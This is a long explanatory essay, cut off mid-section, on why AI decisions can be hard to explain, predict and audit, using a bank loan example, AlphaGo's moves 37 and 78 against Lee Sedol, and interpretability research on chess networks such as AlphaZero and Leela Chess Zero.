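# Opacity in AI decision-making: whether automated decisions can be explained, predicted and audited, and what happens to human agency

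## What makes an AI system's decision opaque?

A decision is opaque when a relevant person cannot find out, or cannot understand, the reasons for it. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use AI systems to make or shape decisions about credit, jobs, medical care and benefits, and often nobody, including the system's makers, can explain a particular decision. Such a system is commonly called a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot see, or cannot follow, what happens in between.

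The definition does not specify to whom a decision is opaque, so this has to be settled in each case. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of the output of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers (weights) that training has adjusted rather than on rules that a person wrote. The applicant learns from a letter that the bank has declined, but not which facts about her counted, whether the bank had them right, or what she could change before she applies again. The branch clerk can also see, say, a score of 540 and a cut-off of 600. He could probably get the technical documentation too, but he could not understand it. The regulator can order the bank to hand over whatever it holds, but she lacks a comparison across cases, and one refusal, however well documented, cannot show whether the bank turns down equally creditworthy people from one neighbourhood more often than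 from another. The engineer has the code, the data and every number in the model, and can rerun the application and get the same refusal, but he cannot explain the reason in words that any of the others could use.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) built a framework on the idea that different stakeholders need different explanations, so anyone trying to make a system transparent must first know which questions to answer. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to know something about it. The loan example supports the second reading, because it involves one system but four kinds of ignorance.

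### How a network turns an input into a decision

The engineer's position is the odd one, and it takes some arithmetic to see how he can have everything and still lack the reason.

The simplest neural network is the perceptron, which dates from 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. Suppose a bank uses one to decide on loans. The inputs are income, debt and time in the current job, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with weights of 3, −2 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5. An applicant at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 gets 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.2 = 0, and the bank refuses her. Anybody can see from the model why she was refused. Debt took 1.4 off her total, and with a debt of 0.4 she would have scored 0.6 and got the loan.

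Modern networks stack such units in layers. Each unit in a middle, or "hidden", layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function (a common one replaces any negative number with zero). The results go on to the next layer, and the last layer produces the score. Even two hidden units can make the weights hard to interpret. Suppose the first computes income minus debt and the second debt minus income, with zero in place of any negative result, and the score is twice the first plus the second. An applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.2 scores 0.8, and if her debt rises to 0.3, her score falls to 0.6. An applicant with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.5 scores 0.2, and if his debt rises to 0.6, his score rises to 0.3. No single weight shows whether debt counts against an applicant, because debt has a minus sign in the first unit and a plus sign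 in the second, and which unit affects the score depends on whether income exceeds debt.

Nobody chose those weights, either. Training typically starts from arbitrary values. It runs past loans through the network, compares the output with whether the borrower repaid, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating these steps many times. Nothing in this procedure makes a hidden unit correspond to a concept a loan officer would recognise, such as "overstretched" or "about to change jobs".

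An engineer can trace every step of a network's computation and still not know why it reached its decision. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, makes this point about image classifiers. Someone with the weights and the input could follow the computation through thousands of artificial neurons and predict the final classification, at least in a smaller network, but it would remain unclear why the network classified the image as it did or how much each neuron contributed. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* even remarks that such networks are, in a sense, not opaque at all, which is true of the arithmetic, since all of it can be inspected. The same work distinguishes the opacity of inference from the opacity of training. The engineer may face both, unable to explain how a loan application led to a refusal or how past loans led to the network's weights.

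A model's size also makes its decisions harder to explain. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the leading language and multimodal models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, mainly weights. A bank's credit model is likely to be far smaller, but explaining it unit by unit would probably still take many pages, since two hidden units took a paragraph.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

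Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) is a usual starting point for explaining where opacity comes from. Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by a lack of technical skill in the people affected, and by a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way humans reason. In *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), the philosopher Danaher restated these categories and reviewed the remedies. The legal scholar Chesterman drew a similar division in *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), with courts and regulators in mind.

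Chesterman's example of secrecy is the sentencing of Eric Loomis, who was arrested in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing, the court ordered a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's likelihood of committing further crimes from one to ten. The company behind COMPAS treats its algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see or question how the program had reached its figures. The judge cited those figures in justifying a six-year prison term. Besides trade secrecy, Danaher gives a second motive for concealment, which is to stop people from gaming a rule. Google has both motives for keeping quiet about how it ranks search results. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, a court can end it by ordering disclosure, or, where publication really would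 invite gaming, the state can appoint auditors to examine the system on the public's behalf.

Companies are not obviously becoming more open of their own accord. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from changes in how the index was compiled. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary of the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several of its 100 indicators stricter, and four of the 13 companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, were new to the list. The two averages are therefore not quite comparable, but they don't support the idea that disclosure is growing.

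Even a fully disclosed system is opaque to people who lack the skill to understand it. If the bank published its source code, most applicants would still not understand how it made its decisions, and neither would the clerk. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and to govern it. The remedies for lack of skill are either slow, such as programming lessons in schools, or rely on other people's expertise, such as that of specialist journalists or, in court, expert witnesses.

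The third source of opacity remains even when the system is open to inspection and the observer is an expert. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, who were considering deep learning (training networks with many layers) to sort collision events. The detectors register 600 million events a second, and the sorting keeps only about 100 of them. With deep learning, nobody could reconstruct why the system kept one event and discarded another. The physicists were working on their own experiment and faced no trade secrets, so neither forced disclosure nor training in programming would help. Danaher thinks the only solution is to redesign the system so that it does not rely on such a mechanism. Chesterman sees more options: developing new kinds of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation, or barring machines from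 making certain decisions.

These sources of opacity are harder to separate than the list suggests. Large programs grow over the years as different teams patch them, until hardly anyone understands the whole. Danaher classes this as intrinsic opacity, whereas Chesterman groups it with complex systems that experts can in principle explain. The disagreement matters in practice because on Chesterman's view a judge should call an expert, but on Danaher's that expert may be unable to explain the program.

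A remedy for the wrong source of opacity tends to look like progress. A regulator who compels a bank to hand over its model's weights ends the secrecy, but can then explain the model's decisions no better than an engineer who already had the weights.

### Opaque to whom, and for how long

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when only the affected person doesn't know the reasons for a decision and the institution could find them if it wanted to. In his example, a bank rejects a credit-card application and may just tell the customer that "the system has decided". This adds the matter of power to Burrell's account, because somebody chose to leave the customer uninformed. A bank that blames a black box when its own staff could produce the reasons is making a false claim.

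When the experts do not know either, Müller calls the opacity standard, or black-box. He adds a third kind, deep opacity, which no expert could remove and which concerns data more than decisions. Nobody can say in advance what a dataset will reveal once someone combines it with another or applies a method that does not exist yet. Analysts have repeatedly re-identified people in records that their publishers thought anonymous. The loan applicant who lets the bank analyse her transactions therefore cannot give fully informed consent, because no one could tell her everything the data might reveal. The distinction between standard and deep opacity is not entirely clear, since Müller also describes standard opacity as partly a limit on what experts *can* know, even after research. The bank's reason for refusing this loan is opaque mainly in the shallow and standard senses.

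*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) had already defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what the person may justifiably believe about the result. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements. The reference to time is useful because people can learn more later. A memo from head office might end the clerk's ignorance, and better research tools might end some of the engineer's.

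The definition is a coarse test for AI, though. Humphreys counts most computer simulation as essentially opaque because no human can examine and justify every element of the computation. That groups a weather forecast with a neural credit score, although scientists wrote the equations behind the forecast and nobody wrote the rule behind the score. Whether a system is opaque also depends on which elements count as "relevant". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that any system based on neural networks will be opaque in principle as well as in practice. That follows easily from Humphreys's definition if every weight is a relevant element. But if the applicant needs only a rougher account that is still true to what caused the refusal, the definition does not settle whether she can have one, and the question is one for research.

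### Algorithm, code and run

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and divides the opacity that remains, even for competent and fully informed people, by which of three kinds of transparency is missing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

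Cosmologists knew the algorithm behind software their field relied on, but they discovered errors in the code when a team implemented the same model in two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. A run can also go wrong when both the algorithm and the code are sound. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. Creel's more troubling case is a risk score that uses a defendant's number of prior arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same offence, the score will reflect that bias. Someone who read the algorithm and the code would find nothing wrong unless they also knew how the data were collected.

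In the loan case, the engineer knows the *learning* algorithm thoroughly, since it comes from a textbook, but lacks functional transparency for the rule that training produced. But the refusal may come from an error in the data, such as a stranger's missed payments that the credit bureau attached to the applicant's file. That fault lies in the run, and a clerk with access to the file could find it without understanding the network. Creel's scheme is useful in practice because it lets people look for the level of transparency that suits their purpose, and it offers partial transparency where full transparency is out of reach.

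### Explained, predicted, audited, contested

People want transparency as a means to four different ends, which are often confused. Explaining a decision means saying why it came out as it did. Predicting means saying in advance what a system will do, how well it will do it, or where it will fail. Auditing means that someone other than the team that built the system checks it or its decisions against a stated standard. A decision is contestable if the affected person can, in practice, challenge it and have it corrected.

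Explaining a decision can mean giving its cause or giving reasons that justify it. Müller points out that the applicant wants both when she asks "why?" The answer "because of your postcode" might describe the cause completely and accurately without justifying the decision.

Being able to explain a decision is different from being able to predict it. In a fair lottery, anyone can explain why ticket 4,417 won (the machine mixed the balls and those numbers came out), but nobody could have predicted it. The reverse can happen when a lender uses an unpublished rule, such as refusing everyone who has changed address twice in a year. After a few hundred applications, local brokers can tell with near certainty which clients will be refused, but they may never learn the rule, or may attribute the refusals to something else that frequent movers share. A copy of a bank's neural network is an even clearer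 example, because whoever holds it can predict every decision by running it but is no closer to knowing the reasons. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* correctly lists unpredictability as something that opacity *can* cause, since the lender's rule and the bank's network are both opaque but predictable.

A regulator can audit a system without fully understanding how it works. Chesterman points to medicine, where regulators approve a drug on the basis of clinical trials even if it is unclear how the drug works. The loan regulator could likewise compare refusal rates and later defaults across neighbourhoods, and might find an unfair pattern that she could not have found by inspecting the weights. But she could complete that audit and still be unable to tell our applicant anything about her own case.

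Whether people can contest a decision depends at least as much on institutions as on knowing how it was made. A lender may tell an applicant that it refused her because her income was £500 below its minimum, yet give her nobody to complain to if the income figure is wrong. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, but a convicted defendant can still appeal. Loomis could appeal too, and his case came close to a hearing in the US Supreme Court, but he could not examine how his risk score was calculated.

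## Why did AlphaGo play move 37, and what could its makers say about it?

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships, by four games to one in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game has become a standard example of a machine decision that nobody can explain. Like the bank's engineer, DeepMind's researchers had the code, the weights and a record of the program's calculations. They had also published their method in detail two months earlier, which makes the case unusually easy to study.

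In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more territory at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but positions are harder to judge. Quanta Magazine (2016) noted that top players rely on intuition and will call a position "good shape", which is hard to translate into something like the point values of chess pieces.

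### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Further training had made the version that played in Seoul stronger. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks.

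The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. It learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, and it predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. Its output therefore estimates how likely a strong human is to play a move, not how good the move is. DeepMind also trained a copy further by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and that copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. But the search worked better with the original, and Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans pick from a wider range of promising moves.

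The value network takes a position and returns one number, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. It learned to predict a game's result by training on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the self-trained policy network had played against itself.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and follows one line of moves until it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored. It evaluates that position by averaging the value network's number with the result of a playout, in which a much cruder and faster move-picker finishes the game for both sides. It then updates the running average of every move along the line with this evaluation. After many simulations, the averages reflect what happens several moves ahead.

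At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score on this rule:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of all simulations that have gone through the move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of times simulations have chosen any move from this position, and n is the number of times they have chosen this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and DeepMind set it to 5 against Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus for moves that a human would probably play and that the search has not tried much. It shrinks as n grows, so the simulation results gradually count for more than the prediction of what a human would play.

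As an example with invented numbers, let c be 2 and N be 10,000, so √N is 100. Most experts would play move A, which has a P of 0.5, an n of 6,000 and a Q of 0.50. Its bonus is 2 × 0.5 × 100 / 6,001, or about 0.017, so it scores 0.517. Hardly any human would play move B, which has a P of 0.001, but the 20 simulations that have tried it give it a Q of 0.55. Its bonus is 2 × 0.001 × 100 / 21, or about 0.010, so it scores 0.560 and the next simulation tries B. If those 20 simulations had averaged 0.45, B would have scored 0.460 and the next simulation would have tried A.

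When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. If the search stopped at this point, AlphaGo would still play A, which has 6,000 visits to B's 20, even though B has the higher average. Silver and colleagues chose the visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers, and an average over 20 simulations can easily be high by luck. B would need about 6,000 more simulations to overtake A, and would get them only if its average stayed high as the program examined the replies. The match version also searched longer when the most visited move did not have the highest average. So AlphaGo can play a move that almost no human would consider, but only after the search has visited it more than any alternative.

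### The move in game 2

AlphaGo played black in game 2, on 10 March. With move 37, it left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played a shoulder hit against a single white stone in another area. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line, farther from the edge than players expected.

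*The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Wired magazine's report that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". Fan Hui, who was watching, said he had never seen a human play it. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, a Go player who followed the broadcast says that Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9-dan), put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming that whoever relayed the moves had made a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply and eventually lost. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the middle of the game, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

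David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, looked at the program's calculations and told Wired that it had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. This figure is P in the selection rule. It explains the audience's surprise but not AlphaGo's choice, because a P that low gives a move almost no bonus in the search. The search must have kept returning to the move because of its Q, the average of the evaluations further down the tree.

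On the day of the game, the Go programmer Kierulf offered a reason that players could understand. In *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), he pointed out that at move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut two of Lee's stones apart, much earlier than professionals usually do. Move 37 helped to make that threat work, and Black ended up with about 10 points of territory in the area. This is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after a decision by a method separate from the one that made it. It may well be right about what the move achieved, but Kierulf worked from the stones on the board, and nothing in his account shows that the same consideration raised Q. His explanation may therefore not be faithful, because a faithful explanation must name what actually caused the output.

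### Move 78

AlphaGo lost game 4 three days later. Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones at move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's posts from that day. He first wrote that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and realised its error only at move 87. He then explained that "thought" and "realisation" meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

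A contributor to *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread on a Go forum, recalled an interview in which Hassabis said the program had given the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. The contributor inferred that few simulations would have examined it before Lee played it. That fits the selection rule, which also chooses the opponent's replies inside the search. A reply with a tiny P gets few visits unless its early results are good, so the search can drop a strong reply, as it dropped move B when B's average was 0.45. The search had overcome an equally low probability in game 2, but it apparently did not do so here.

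However, thin search before move 78 cannot be the whole explanation. Once Lee's stone was on the board, the program no longer had to predict whether he would play there, yet the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning. The network's estimates for the positions that followed must have been wrong. In *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a later open-source Go program, writes that such programs are weakest in long tactical fights that need exact calculation, where human professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best of them.

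DeepMind's team could see when AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell, but not why the estimate had been wrong. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the next day's activities, including a sightseeing tour, so that the team could look for the fault. At move 79, the researchers could not tell from the 70% on the screen whether the estimate was sound, and they had no separate account of the position to check it against.

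### What the makers could read off

Silver and colleagues printed AlphaGo's figures for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui. The figures include the value network's estimate for the position after each possible move, the averages from the search (separately for the value network and the playouts), the policy network's probabilities, and the share of simulations each move received. They also include the most visited line of play, which is effectively a forecast of how the game would continue. Fan Hui played a different reply from the one forecast, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred the forecast move.

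With such a record, the makers can truthfully explain why AlphaGo chose one move over another. They might report the sequence the search predicted after the chosen move, with an estimated 64% chance of winning, compared with 61% for the alternative (these figures are invented). The goal its designers set is also enough to explain one class of odd-looking moves, in which AlphaGo gives up points when it is ahead. As Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes, AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50.

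The search doesn't show why one position is worth 64% and another 61%, because it only collects and averages such numbers. About half the weight in each evaluation comes from the value network. DeepMind's team had chosen that network's inputs, which included the colour of each stone, the number of empty points next to its group and the number of stones a move would capture. But like the bank's engineer, the team could not translate the network's operations into the concepts that players use, such as "heavy" stones or *aji*, the possibilities that remain latent in a position. They could not explain the policy network's probabilities in those terms either. Move 37 is therefore opaque because of the two networks, while the search that uses them is fairly easy to follow.

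Interpreting the moves also required skill at Go, and the people with access to AlphaGo's numbers were not strong players. The programmers told NPR that they could not play well enough to test the program for weaknesses. Professionals who could have interpreted the moves did not have the numbers until later. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) describes commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui and two 9-dan professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, who could use the assessments that AlphaGo had made during play. The reasons in these commentaries still came from the humans, although AlphaGo's figures could support them. For example, DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, the commentary on game 5, explains that Black's stones are overconcentrated (too many of them doing too little) and that he has lost more through inefficiency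 than he gained from some exchanges.

### Does move 37 show that AI is unfathomable?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later wrote that the move "made no sense" when AlphaGo played it and that it proved pivotal as the end of the game approached. He described AlphaGo and GPT-4, a language model, as black boxes whose decisions rest on "opaque and impossibly intricate chains of minute signals". The historian Yuval Noah Harari took this up in an essay for the Guardian in August 2024, which CleanTechnica's *How "Move 37" Revealed The Perils Of AI* summarises. For Harari the move demonstrated that AI is alien, because it explored areas of the game that millions of players had never considered, and that it is unfathomable, because even afterwards Suleyman and his team could not explain how AlphaGo had decided to play it. (Harari also draws a conclusion about democracy and power, which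 needs separate arguments.)

Harari's claim that AlphaGo's decision was unfathomable is partly wrong. The team could explain the procedure AlphaGo used to choose moves, and had published it before the match. Silver could even report the probability of move 37. But Harari is right that the team had no explanation in Go terms that accurately reflected what the networks computed. This is a serious gap, because it can hide mistakes. After move 78, the researchers could not see an error in the value network until its estimate collapsed. Still, the team's lack of an explanation in 2016 does not show that none can be found, and researchers have since made some progress in identifying what such networks have learned.

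Later engine analysis gives little support to the dramatic version of the story and suggests that move 37 was good but not pivotal. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the engine KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's developer adds that the engine's estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, that both players had other options about as good, and that Lee's reply was fine. Suleyman was also wrong to describe both live commentators as professionals of the highest ranking. Redmond was one, but Chris Garlock, his partner on the English broadcast, was the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). At DeepMind, Hassabis still presents the move, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), as a single creative play that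 demonstrated the potential of AI.

Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25%, some 2,500 times the 1 in 10,000 that Silver reported for AlphaGo. Much of the difference probably comes from training, since AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict human moves, whereas KataGo's developer describes its networks as generalising from an enormous amount of self-play. AlphaGo's figure therefore measured how unusual the move was among human players in 2016, and is weak evidence of how hard it was to find. The developer doubts that finding it required deep calculation, because the variations are not very complicated. The hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will be favourable over the next 50 to 100 moves, and in his view strong human players make the same kind of judgement, though less well.

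On one point, though, the developer comes close to Harari. He thinks the move probably cannot be given a real, practical explanation in words, as opposed to one that merely satisfies curiosity, because it comes down to an overall preference for some positions over others. He has studied a great many engine analyses but calls himself an expert player, not a master, and a stronger player might find more to say. KataGo cannot settle the matter because it is also a neural network, and we can learn from its rating that the move was good, but not why. If "unfathomable" means only that no short, faithful explanation can be put into words, move 37 may qualify, but so may many human moves. The London Review of Books (2016) called Lee's move 78 a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition".

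### Why a Go move is a poor model for a loan refusal

Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, called games the perfect platform for developing and testing AI algorithms quickly. The features that make games suitable are mostly missing when a system makes decisions about people. In Go, both players see the whole board, chance plays no part and the rules never change, so the program could train on millions of games against itself, each with a definite winner. A bank cannot generate loan histories this way. It sees only an applicant's file, which may be wrong, and the economy in which she would repay may differ from the one in the training data. If the bank refuses her, it never learns whether she would have repaid.

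The players also agree on the goal, which is to win. Even here the designers had a choice to make, since few human players would choose a narrow but surer victory over a slightly riskier chance of crushing an opponent. In lending, people disagree about the goal. A bank may want to maximise profit, a regulator may want equal treatment across neighbourhoods, and an applicant may think a missed payment during an illness should not count against her. A system can pursue the bank's goal perfectly and still make a decision that the others have good reason to reject.

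Finally, a game of Go ends with a score, so professionals who could not evaluate move 37 could wait for the result, and stronger engines later evaluated the move itself. Such evidence that a decision was sound makes it easier to accept without an explanation. When a bank refuses an applicant, she has no final score to wait for, and the bank owes her some justification. AlphaGo's makers did not owe Lee one, because he had agreed to play, knew the rules, and could answer move 37 with a move of his own.

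## How much of a superhuman game player's reasoning can be recovered?

Since 2016, researchers have tried, mostly in chess, to translate the numbers inside game-playing networks into ideas that players would recognise. Chess suits this work because older chess engines contain hand-written formulas for human ideas such as king safety. Researchers can score a position with one of these formulas, then look for the same score inside a network. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor at DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It searches much as AlphaGo did, but a single network produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of the result.

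### Human concepts in a self-taught network

As a network processes a position, every unit in every layer produces a number called its activation. A linear probe tests whether the activations in a layer contain a particular piece of information. The researcher picks a concept, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict it. The fitting changes only the weights in this sum, not the network. If the sum also gives the right answer for positions not used in the fitting, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form.

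McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, built probes for the components of the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and for 116 concepts they programmed themselves. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others, for every layer and at different stages of the network's training. Because a probe might compute a simple concept from the board alone, they also ran the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network with random weights. For many concepts, scores were low in both comparisons. In AlphaZero, scores for these concepts also stayed low until about 32,000 of its million training steps. After that, they rose quickly from layer to layer and levelled off, typically by the tenth of its 20 layers. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it must have learned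 something close to these concepts through play alone.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe predicting Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula counted the queen as still on the board, but AlphaZero's activations apparently already reflected its loss.

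However, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe finds a correlation and does not show that the network uses the concept. For example, a probe might recover an applicant's age from the activations of a bank's credit network because age correlates with time in a job, even if the network didn't use age to calculate the score. The match with human formulas was also incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations predicted Stockfish's measure of threats increasingly well at first, then less well.

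In a different chess network, the match with human concepts weakens in the deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best probes detected concepts such as knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. On Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that the model relies on memorised patterns.

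The evidence does not fully support the first conclusion. A falling score shows that a probe can no longer detect the concept easily, which could also happen if the late layers have already used the information and are now choosing a move. The evidence for memorisation is stronger. Although the Chess960 test had only 40 positions per concept, the model's play also drops from grandmaster level to nearly amateur level in that variant.

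### Teaching grandmasters something new

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack. They began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves, since those positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

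For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for the preference and that a list of weights, one per activation, can represent it. The weighted sum must be higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one at every step. Suppose a layer has three units (AlphaZero's have up to 16,384). After one move the activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred line and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 on the rejected line. After two moves they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 against 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the condition, with sums of 1.6 against 1.2 and then 1.5 against 0.9. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 also satisfy it, and the method selects them over the first set because it minimises the total size of the weights, which removes activations irrelevant to the concept. If a plan works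 by avoiding something, the weighted sum must instead be lower along the preferred line.

This procedure generates many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept should help the student more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

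The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the patterns in each set separately, and kept the concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was consistently closer. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes is more likely to be unusual in human play, but the test can't rule out that a human has thought of it before.

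The surviving concepts have no names. In one example, most players would keep attacking the enemy king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They therefore taught the concepts through examples, as chess coaches do with themed puzzles.

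Their pupils were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table gives the published percentages and the number of puzzles they imply.

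| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth gained only one puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The student network had a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games as a control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from general practice at guessing its moves. Kramnik had also co-authored the earlier probing study, so he already knew something of AlphaZero's style. The preprint says the results "show" an improvement, while the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev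 and colleagues, 2025), uses the slightly more cautious "suggest".

The players' comments are perhaps better evidence than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The moved pawn weakens Black's king and makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle had put the bishop on its natural square at once, but after seeing the calculations called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what the weakness was good for. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another player found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept, where AlphaZero prioritised space over winning back material. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

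### Look-ahead inside the network

AlphaZero and similar engines plan by searching, but their neural networks might also look ahead before any search begins. The evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. Its network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares.

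Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in this network in 2024, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek recount in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). They used mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes by examining and altering its internal activity. Their puzzles had one clearly best line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. In the first experiment, they changed a position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the network's answer changed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. If that square mattered, the network would give the correct first move a lower probability. The square where the player's *second* move would land had an unusually large effect, although that move had not yet been played.

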